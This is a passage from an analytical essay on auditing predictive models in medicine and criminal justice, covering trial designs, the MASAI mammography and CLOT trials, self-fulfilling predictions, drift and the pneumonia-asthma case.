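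Auditors should compare decisions with recommendations separately for each group. Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, and judges release 800 of the Black defendants and 900 of the white defendants. Judges would then be detaining twice as many Black defendants as white defendants against the tool's advice, even if its error rates were identical for both groups. Some of these departures may be justified, because judges have information about defendants that the tool does not use.

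### Silent running and staged roll-outs

In silent running, the model scores live cases but staff do not see the scores. Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model this way. Silent running shows how accurate the model is on live data and how many alerts staff would receive, but not how they would respond. The model may also spot a disease that staff have missed, and they would not be told. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a compromise used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the model's result, but any examination the model scored above a set level went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

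In a staged roll-out, a hospital switches the model on in one ward after another. Researchers can then compare the change in outcomes on wards that have the model with the change on wards still waiting for it. This is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, which mixes the model's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Suppose deaths fall from 5% to 4% on wards that get the model, and from 5% to 4.2% on wards that don't. The model's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, rather than the full point that a before-and-after comparison would suggest. This estimate assumes that deaths would otherwise have fallen equally on both sets of wards. That assumption is easier to defend if the hospital chooses the order of the wards at random, in what researchers call a stepped-wedge design.

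The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Verma and colleagues in which deaths fell after a model was introduced. When the researchers accounted for changes in a comparison group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the model had no effect.

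An auditor can also compare patients who scored just above the alert threshold with patients who scored just below it, since the two groups differ in little except the alert. In the same review, Gallo and colleagues found that, near the threshold, staff escalated care less often for patients with an alert. This method doesn't measure the alert's effect on the sickest patients, who score far above the threshold.

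A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or whole wards by chance to care with or without the model. If researchers randomise patients, one doctor may treat people in both groups and apply what they learned from using the model to patients without scores. Randomising wards reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per ward and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients. For 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02, that is about three times as many.

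### Trials of clinical alerts

The CLOT trial tested a model that predicts blood clots in hospitalised children. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,427 admissions to a children's hospital in Nashville. The model had an AUC of 0.80 and predicted 86% of the clots. In the intervention group, a haematologist reviewed patients with a predicted risk of at least 2.5% and advised their doctors whether to give a blood thinner.

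| Step in the intervention group | Admissions |
|---|---|
| Model predicted a high risk | 974 |
| Research team reviewed the patient | 490 |
| Team recommended a blood thinner | 287 |
| Doctors started it | 74 |

The team did not work at weekends or on holidays, so it never reviewed about half of the high-risk patients. Doctors rejected nearly three quarters of the recommendations, sometimes because the patient was about to go home. Clots occurred in 0.9% of admissions in the intervention group and 0.7% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

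This result is weak evidence about whether the drug prevents clots. About 5% of high-risk patients in the control group had a clot. Even if the drug halved that risk, treating 74 such patients would prevent only about two clots, too few for the trial to detect. The trial does show that using an accurate model in this way did not help patients.

The trial also illustrates why researchers compare the groups as randomised. Patients whose doctors followed the advice and treated them had higher predicted risks to begin with than those whose doctors did not, so their higher rate of clots (9.5% against 4.2%) does not show that the drug was harmful. The 9.5% also represents only seven clots. After adjusting for predicted risk, Walker and colleagues found no difference.

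Trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one in Thailand in which the model had an AUC of 0.93. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Another trial combined a simpler warning flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The second hospital had more room for improvement, but the message to the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the warning. A third trial, by Scott and colleagues, found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. Most studies don't measure what happens when a model is used, and only three of the 11 reviewed in *Advances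 in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* did so.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for using an opaque model comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one supported by Transpara 1.7.0, a deep learning model.

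Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The model gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or more, and radiologists saw these marks after a first look without them. The researchers told radiologists to recall women whose examinations ranked in the top 1% for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

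The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

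| | With the model | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the model detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 12% lower with the model. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Any increase was therefore probably smaller than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but the trial does not show that the model reduced interval cancers.

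The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from the 76 additional cancers detected at screening in the model group, which had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so, apart from chance, most of the extra detections must correspond to cancers that went undetected in the control group throughout the follow-up. Finding such cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and these were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not include deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

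How much time AI saves radiologists also depends on recalls, which take longer than readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take up more time than a programme saves by replacing one of its two readers with AI. In MASAI, the recall rate was 2.1% with the model and 1.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

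These results did not require anyone to understand how the network calculated its scores. The marks showed radiologists where to look but did not explain the scores. The trial tested the scores, marks and instructions together, so it did not test what would happen if a clinic hid the scores from its radiologists. According to Medical Device Network, the researchers thought that seeing the score helped radiologists, who might raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely.

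Denmark introduced AI into its breast screening programme. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection then rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, similar to the increase in Sweden. False positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, an improvement not found in the MASAI trial. Denmark had no randomised control group, so it is hard to tell how much of that fall was due to the model.

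### Objections to trials of medical AI

Genin and Grote accept that randomised trials are the best way to estimate a treatment's average effect, but they are concerned that randomising patients does not remove every bias when the treatment is advice to a doctor. Most of the trials they reviewed involved between four and eight clinicians. If researchers randomly divide three senior and three junior doctors into two equal groups, there is a one in ten chance that all the seniors will end up together, and the effect of their experience could then be mistaken for an effect of the model. Genin and Grote recommend that each doctor treat some patients with the model and some without. The MASAI trial did something similar by having its 16 radiologists roll a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

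Doctors who know they are competing with a machine may also work harder than usual. One colonoscopy trial tried to prevent this by giving the control group a sham system that flagged bubbles and debris. Genin and Grote object that this compares help from a model with deliberate distraction, which exaggerates the model's benefit. They suggest having a hidden human generate the control group's alerts, although such a trial would show only whether the model is better than a human assistant. The radiologists in MASAI knew which group they were reading, so extra effort could have contributed to the result. But recruitment lasted 20 months, and Genin and Grote expect novelty effects to fade in trials longer than a few weeks.

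Trials should also measure outcomes that matter to patients. Some colonoscopy models detect more small polyps, but whether removing these prevents cancer is debatable. Interval cancers, which MASAI measured, are closer to what patients care about. Even a long trial may miss a gradual loss of skill among doctors, because junior doctors who always work with a model may never develop the expertise of the doctors who tested it.

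Most of these problems also affect before-and-after studies, so they are reasons to design better trials rather than to avoid trials. Vanderbilt University Medical Center argues for randomising patients during routine care, and says US drug regulators would never accept the excuses for not randomising that people tolerate in AI.

### When a successful model looks inaccurate

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a 20% risk of death and the other 9,000 have a 2% risk. Without the model, 200 of the first group and 180 of the second would die. With it, staff treat everyone in the first group, and the treatment halves that group's deaths to 100.

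An auditor who compares predictions with outcomes will find that the model predicted twice as many deaths among flagged patients as occurred. The AUC will have fallen from 0.72 to 0.63 because treatment saved some of the patients the model correctly flagged. The hospital might withdraw the model for poor performance or recalibrate it. Recalibration would lower the flagged patients' scores to 10%. If staff treat only patients who score above 15%, they will stop treating this group, and 200 of the next 1,000 such patients will die.

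The reverse can happen when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones.

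The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 patients with each kind of tumour. Before the hospital introduced the model, everyone received radiotherapy.

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to survive six months | 600 | 400 |
| Survived before the model | 600 | 400 |
| Survived after the model | 600 | 250 |

Under the new policy, 150 patients lose their chance of surviving six months. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because the difference between the two groups has grown. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many such cases and found that harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

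Calibration gives a better warning here, because the model predicted 400 survivors among patients with fast-growing tumours but only 250 survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has done nothing useful. Either nobody's treatment changed, or treatment changed only for patients whose outcomes the change didn't affect. The proof covers a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everybody or nobody and the mix of patients stays the same. The warning disappears if the hospital retrains the model on the new records. The model will then predict 250 survivors and be perfectly calibrated, while patients with fast-growing tumours still go without a treatment that would help them.

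### Keeping a comparison group

The remedy is to find out what happens when the model isn't used. Walker and colleagues calculated the clot model's accuracy only in the control group, where doctors never received its advice. A hospital can do the same after a trial by continuing to withhold alerts for a random sample of patients.

Suppose a hospital withholds alerts for 100 of the 1,000 high-risk patients in the first example. About 20 of the 100 will die, as the model predicted. The 95% confidence interval for their death rate runs from about 12% to 28%, which excludes the 10% death rate among treated patients. But alerts would have saved about ten of the 20. Withholding alerts is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the model helps than after a trial has shown that it does.

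Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test of whether a model is safe to introduce is a trial that randomises caregivers. Where such a trial is impractical, they suggest smaller clinical studies might be the next best option. They also think hospitals may sometimes need to track treatments and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, a hospital that tracked outcomes by type of tumour would see survival fall from 40% to 25% in one group. Tracking costs less than a trial, but other changes in care could cause the same fall.

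### Drift and delayed outcomes

Even if a trial has shown that a model helps, its performance can drift as patients, borrowers or working practices change. Inputs and scores are available at once, so auditors can monitor them every week. Lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now (a) with the share when they validated the model (e), and adds up the results for all bands:

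PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

The population stability index measures how far the distribution of a model's scores has shifted. If the low, medium and high risk bands used to contain 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants and now contain 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is 0.06. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, although the share of high-risk applicants has grown by half. The index also misses changes in how scores relate to outcomes. In a recession, applicants may default twice as often as before, but if their scores haven't changed, the index will be zero.

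Auditors can detect that kind of drift only from outcomes, which may take years to arrive. VantageScore's target covers 24 months, so a lender that checks the score against this target cannot finish checking loans made in January 2025 until January 2027. Reoffending in England and Wales is also measured over two years. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. Auditors can use earlier signs, such as a first missed payment or a new arrest, but many borrowers who miss one payment catch up, and courts clear some people who are arrested.

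In hospitals, outcomes are often known within days, but the auditor still has to work out why they changed. If fewer flagged patients die than predicted, the treatment may be working or the patients may be less ill than before. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by using a comparison group treated without the alerts, where deaths will fall only if something else has changed.

### Updates after a trial

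A trial tests one version of a model. MASAI began in 2021 and reported its main outcome in January 2026, but US regulators had cleared a newer version of Transpara in December 2024, according to Medical Device Network. The newer version may be better, but if it gives different scores, different women will have their mammograms read twice.

An auditor can run both versions on the trial's stored mammograms and count how many examinations would move between single and double reading. If very few would, the trial's results probably still apply. If many would, the auditor can check the new version's accuracy against the known cancers, but cannot tell how radiologists would have responded to the new scores and marks. Regulators have their own rules on which updates need new evidence.

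Models that keep learning while in use are even harder to test because they have no fixed version. Genin and Grote warn that such a model could treat groups fairly during validation and develop a bias later, and they call for trial protocols designed for this problem. Vanderbilt University Medical Center favours adaptive platform trials, which test successive versions in one continuing trial. This would keep the evidence up to date, but a hospital would have to keep randomising patients for as long as the developer kept changing the model.

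## Whether an audit needs causal or theoretical understanding

An auditor can compare a model's scores with outcomes, query the model and run a trial of it without knowing why its predictions come true. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such an audit is complete. Part of the disagreement arises because an auditor could try to understand three different things: how the model computes its scores, why the patterns it has learned hold in the world, and how the setting where people use it could change.

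Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. An auditor who understands only the computation can say how much an order raises the score, but not why doctors order antibiotics or when they might order more. One who understands the pattern knows that orders accompany sepsis because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. An auditor who understands the setting can foresee that if surgeons began giving antibiotics to every patient before an operation, scores would rise on surgical wards without any increase in sepsis.

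### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known case in this debate comes from a US project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tested a method that learned readable rules, one of which predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

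The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients was true of the records, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and they chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

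They also knew how to deal with the asthma problem in a neural network, for example by removing that input or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because of patterns they didn't know about. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

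Finding the asthma pattern did not require understanding how a network computes. An auditor can switch the asthma entry from no to yes in a few hundred records and see the predicted risk fall, whatever the type of model. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later analysed has 46 inputs, so a list of every input's average effect would fit on a page. A program can easily test all 1,035 pairs of inputs, but a doctor would not want to read through them.

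Comparing predicted with observed deaths among patients with asthma would not have revealed the problem, because these patients did die less often and the predictions for them were accurate.

Recognising the danger took the medical knowledge that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the knowledge that the project intended to keep low-risk patients out of hospital. The same pattern would be harmless to an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current care, which could use the model as it is, as Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. O'Neil's approach, which leaves the question of why to others, would have worked up to this point.

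Explaining the pattern took causal knowledge of how hospitals had treated patients with asthma, and the explanation affects whether the model should be edited. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer model, one that graphs the effect of each input, to the records of 14,199 patients. This model also lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that the last two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted to investigate before editing the model because an edit would make the predictions worse if they were wrong.

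The readable rule still had an advantage over queries, because people could notice the problem with asthma without looking for it. An auditor can get much of this benefit from an opaque model by testing every input and showing the results to a doctor. Caruana also advises being suspicious of sudden jumps in risk at round numbers, such as a particular age, because they almost always come from human decisions or policies rather than biology. A step test will find such jumps without anyone opening the model.

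### The argument from track record

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. But plausible theories have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

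*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) compares machine learning models with knowledge about drugs. Both rest on associations, owe little to theory and leave the inner workings obscure. Medicine manages the risks by testing drugs in trials, though the weaknesses remain. London concludes that regulators should ask for evidence that a model performs a specific task well, rather than demand an explanation. A general preference for simpler but less accurate models would leave some patients undiagnosed.

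Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe two replies. Herzog, and later Boge and Mosig, argue that accuracy alone cannot justify trust, which also requires accountability and explanations that scientists can test. Other critics deny that hospitals must give up accuracy to get a readable model. The pneumonia data partly support them. The newer model with the readable graphs reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly above boosted trees (0.849) and random forests (0.846), although Caruana and colleagues did not include a neural network in this comparison.

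Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, generalize the argument from track record. Computer simulations involve far more steps than anyone could check, so no one could justifiably believe their results if that required checking every step. Durán and Formanek therefore adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine, because a good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from a bad machine, gives you reason to expect another tomorrow.

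Ordinary reliabilism doesn't require people to show that the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek do expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to test a simulation, although they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. They list four sources of evidence:

- verification that the program carries out the intended mathematics, and validation of its results against the world
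- robustness analysis, which examines whether different models agree
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the same approach to medical AI.

These sources don't all transfer easily to learned models. Verification would have caught the wrong weight in OxRec's Dutch software, because there was a published formula to compare it with. Nobody writes down in advance the function that a neural network should learn, so audits have to rely more on validation. Agreement between models can also mislead. The readable rules, the logistic regression and the newer pneumonia model all associated asthma with a lower risk, because they learned from patients whom hospitals had treated in the same way. Their agreement showed that the pattern was in the records, but not that it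 was safe to act on. Expert knowledge, the source that Durán and Formanek rate as weak, exposed the danger.

Reliabilism also leaves open how to tell whether two situations are similar. Durán and Formanek say a process that has been reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. The pneumonia model was reliable as long as hospitals kept sending asthma patients to intensive care. Following its recommendations would have ended that practice, even if the patients, hospitals and software had stayed the same.

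One answer is to trust an opaque method only where something else can check it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines how astronomers reconstruct pictures of black holes from sparse and noisy radio signals. Astronomers cannot check a picture against the black hole itself, but Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can still rely on opaque machine learning methods, without explanations, if other methods independently check the results. In medicine, a doctor's knowledge of asthma counts as an independent check on a model, but a second model trained on the same hospital records would not.

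### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A drug trial shows that a certain dose, given on a certain schedule to certain patients, improves a certain outcome over a certain period. Outside those limits, doctors have to judge whether their patient is similar enough. Ratti and Zuchowski think developers should assemble equivalent information about a model, including who is meant to use it, the equipment and data it needs, its accuracy in each subgroup, and the decisions it is for. This information should show whether the model worked where its developers tested it and help people judge whether it will work somewhere else.

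The comparison between models and drugs is weakest on whether results carry over to other patients. Most drugs act on biology that patients share, but a risk score also depends on how local staff record symptoms, order tests and treat people. Michigan and Emory, for example, needed very different thresholds for Epic's revised sepsis model, whereas few drugs need doses that vary so much between hospitals. A model's good result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that it will work at another than a drug's would be.

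Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and Ratti and Zuchowski want the same for models. They distinguish what a tool does from what people want to achieve with it. The pneumonia model sorted patients by risk of death, but the hospitals wanted to decide whom to admit. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that the remedy was a record of what the data contained, rather than a simpler model. Anyone who had written down that the deaths in the data reflected the treatment patients already received would have seen that the model could not be used to decide who needed that treatment.

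This seems right, and an auditor doesn't have to suspect asthma in particular, because every patient's outcome partly reflects the care they received. But a warning about this would apply to nearly every model trained on hospital records, and people tend to ignore warnings that general. The asthma rule made the problem concrete enough to stop the neural networks from being used.

Predictive models also change more often than drugs do. An aspirin tablet contains the same drug as it did a century ago, so evidence about it accumulates. Lithium has been used for half a century, whereas Epic replaced its first sepsis model within a decade. A model that changes every year cannot build up the kind of record that made it reasonable to prescribe aspirin without a theory of how it worked. Ratti and Zuchowski recommend documenting whether and how developers retrain a model, but users learn from this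 only that the old evidence may no longer apply.

Theory can also expose errors that do not show up in accuracy figures. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a model by Poore and colleagues that detected cancer from traces of microbes in tumour samples, with a reported accuracy of 95% to 100%. Gihawi and colleagues later showed that many of the supposed microbial sequences were probably human DNA, a common contaminant in databases of microbial genomes. There was already a clue in the results, because some of the microbes the model associated with cancer had never been found in humans and some came from extreme environments. To notice this, a biologist needed a list of the microbes the model relied on, but did not need to follow its computation.

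### What connects a model to the world

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that the health sciences base causal claims on both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, such as a correlation or a trial result, and evidence of a mechanism by which it does so. A correlation may have another source, and a plausible mechanism may have no noticeable effect in practice, as the history of breast surgery shows.

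The thesis is controversial. Ratti and Zuchowski note that evidence-based medicine, the movement that made randomised trials the standard for judging treatments, gives little weight to mechanisms. Its supporters would say that a good enough trial establishes a causal claim by itself. Both sides can agree that the thesis applies only to causal claims. An auditor can establish from outcomes alone that patients with a score of 20 die more often than patients with a score of 10, because this is not a causal claim.

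The claim that using a model saves lives is causal. If Russo and Williamson are right, an auditor who makes this claim needs evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence from a trial. The relevant mechanism is how the score affects the patient, not how the network's weights produce the score. In the Swedish mammography trial, the mechanism worked through second readings and marks on the images. In the CLOT trial, it mostly failed because few high-risk patients received the blood thinner. Auditors can collect this kind of evidence by counting what staff do, even if the model is completely opaque.

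In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to scientists learning about the world from a model is what she calls link uncertainty, rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent, and even a transparent model can have it. In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling simulated a neighbourhood on a checkerboard, using two types of coin to represent two groups of people. Any coin with fewer than 30% of its own type among its neighbours moved to an empty square, and the board ended up segregated. Anyone could follow every move, but the model could not explain segregation in real cities until researchers had evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours influence where they move.

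Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence linking its inputs to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Future diseases, from medical records | Partial: some inputs may reflect doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Sexual orientation, from photographs on dating sites | Weak: the network picks up grooming and conventions for profile pictures |

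The last network had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when given five photographs of each person. Its developers took this as support for the theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But prenatal hormones do not determine how people pose for a dating profile, so the network's accuracy was not evidence for the theory. People can learn different things from the three networks, although nobody can follow any of their computations.

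Sullivan argues that people can learn from a model only if they know in broad terms how the developers trained it. Tests such as saliency maps can help rule out obvious shortcuts. In a later article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan adds that the more harm a mistake could do, the stronger the evidence from outside the model has to be, and the more transparency people should demand of the model itself.

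Link uncertainty can help an auditor decide where to look. Existing knowledge about moles gives some reason to expect an accurate skin cancer model to stay accurate on new patients of the same kind. The network that predicts diseases from medical records has less of this support. It did surprisingly badly at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having the test does not single out people at risk. Any of its other predictions that depend on which tests doctors order could fail when ordering habits change.

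Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why knowing how the model works does not remove this uncertainty. They show that even when a model is accurate and an explanation correctly describes what it does, the explanation may not describe how the world works, although scientists often infer that it does. An accuracy test compares predictions with outcomes, and a test of an explanation compares it with the model. Neither comparison includes the causes of the outcomes, so even perfect results on both would leave the causes unknown.

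The pneumonia model, for example, accurately predicted that fewer patients with asthma would die, and a correct explanation would say that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Anyone who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be wrong. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to test by other means. Most of the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the stroke models failed such a test in later patients, and those that held were still only correlations.

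Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that if a model has predicted well for a population, people may believe its next prediction for that population without knowing why the model works. The two positions conflict only when somebody uses the model to support a claim about causes.

### Which changes break a predictor

Causal knowledge also helps an auditor foresee which changes will make a model fail. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, the symptoms that were typical at first may become less common.

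In an invented example, 2% of people without COVID-19 report a loss of smell. The table shows, for three sets of conditions, the chance that a person who reports it has COVID-19.

| | People with COVID-19 | Share of them who lose their smell | Chance of COVID-19 given loss of smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developers trained the model | 10% | 60% | 77% |
| After infections fall | 1% | 60% | 23% |
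| After a new variant spreads | 10% | 10% | 36% |

A model that still gives everyone with a loss of smell a 77% risk will be badly wrong in both new situations. When infections fall, the disease still causes the same symptoms, so a rule that flags everyone with a loss of smell will still catch 60% of cases and wrongly flag 2% of people without the disease. The developers can correct the probabilities if they know the new infection rate. When a new variant spreads, the rule catches only 10% of cases, and the developers need records of newly diagnosed patients to find out which symptoms now indicate the disease.

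An auditor who knows which way causation runs can tell which figures to check first after a change. COVID-19 causes its symptoms, so when the disease becomes more or less common, the probability that someone with a given symptom has it also changes. Smoking, by contrast, causes lung cancer. If more people in a town take up smoking, the town will have more lung cancer, but the risk for a smoker of a given age and history can stay the same, so a model that predicts cancer from smoking could remain well calibrated.

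Human decisions can also create a pattern, as they did with asthma and pneumonia. The pattern can disappear as soon as a hospital changes its policy, even if patients and diseases stay the same. Auditors can therefore check whether each important input predicts the outcome through biology, money or somebody's decision and, if it's a decision, whether anyone plans to change it.

Ratti and Zuchowski argue that people can anticipate a change like the new variant only if they know which symptoms the model uses or can connect what it has learned to knowledge of the disease. Querying the model can reveal which symptoms it uses, and virologists can say which of those are likely to change. An auditor without this knowledge can still notice the failure by monitoring outcomes, but only after the model has misdiagnosed enough people for the errors to stand out.

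Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that comes close to the best possible average result under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the facts that affect that result. The agent observes some facts and then chooses an action. A shift changes how one or more of the facts come about, and the agent is told which shift has occurred. The closer the agent comes to the best result, the more accurate its causal model must be. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's action does not change the facts that affect the result and the best action depends on the shift.

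The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose that treating patients is better than not treating them by an unknown amount a in one environment, and worse by a known amount b in another. If a share q of cases come from the first environment, a perfect agent will treat when

q × a > (1 − q) × b

If the agent starts treating when q passes 0.25, a must be three times b. An observer can work out how the facts affect one another by repeating such comparisons for many different shifts.

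An auditor can measure how well a model performs in 20 hospitals without knowing what causes the outcomes it predicts. The theorem is about what a sufficiently robust agent must have learned, so it does not imply that an auditor needs a causal model too. Good performance in 20 hospitals also does not show that a risk score has learned the causes, because the theorem requires success under a far wider range of shifts. More usefully, the theorem implies that an agent that has learned only correlations must do badly under at least one of those shifts. Ordinary risk scores are not agents of this kind, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a score will keep working under changes nobody has tested. An auditor still needs to know the setting to judge which untested changes are likely.

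### Predicting risk and choosing treatment

A hospital needs only a predictive model to estimate how many pneumonia patients will die under its present care, but to decide whom to admit, it needs to compare what would happen to the same patient with and without admission, which is a causal question. The table gives invented figures for two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
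| Usual care | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| Deaths with usual care | 50 | 80 |
| Deaths if sent home | 200 | 90 |

A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a 5% risk for the first group and an 8% risk for the second. If the hospital sends home everyone with a risk below 6%, it will send home the patients with asthma, and 150 more of them will die. Sending home the other group instead would have caused 10 extra deaths. The hospital would be sending home the patients who benefit most from being there, even though the model's predictions are accurate for both groups.

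The last row of the table is missing from the records because the hospital never sent these patients home. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the missing outcomes are for patients who did not receive a particular kind of care. London points out that with detailed data on treatments, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That would work only if some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care and were otherwise similar to those who received it. But doctors may have kept patients out of intensive care because their asthma was mild.

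Even a correct estimate of the risk at home would not be enough to decide whom to admit. A patient with terminal cancer might have a 60% risk of dying if they stay at home and a 59% risk in hospital, so admission would help them less than someone whose risk it lowers from 20% to 5%. Ranking patients by risk works well if, for example, a treatment halves everybody's risk, because the patients at highest risk without it then benefit most. But that the treatment has this effect is itself a causal claim and needs evidence.

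Mattioli and Pelillo make a similar distinction for explanations. They suggest that feature attribution may be enough when a doctor only wants to tell a patient about a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires an explanation based on mechanisms or on what would happen otherwise. Even a perfectly faithful attribution from the pneumonia model could not meet that higher standard, because the model contains no information about patients with asthma who stayed at home.

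The same gap makes the model hard to repair. Caruana and colleagues could delete the effect of asthma from their newer model, but that would treat asthma as harmless. They could redraw the graph so that asthma raised the risk, but they would have to choose by how much, and they could not get that number from the records. Removing asthma from the data and retraining might not work either, because a model could learn much the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the records.

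Researchers could find the missing number by randomly assigning patients with asthma to intensive care or home, but no ethics committee would allow it. They could instead compare hospitals that have different admission policies but otherwise similar patients, or rely on what doctors know about how asthma affects the lungs during an infection. Evidence of mechanism matters most when, as here, a trial that would make it unnecessary can't be run.

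A trial of the whole system, in which some hospitals used the model to decide admissions and others did not, could eventually have revealed the harm, but only after patients with asthma had died at home. If these patients were a small share of the total, the overall death rate might barely have changed, and the researchers would have had to think of counting them separately.

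## What bank supervisors, medical regulators and courts accept

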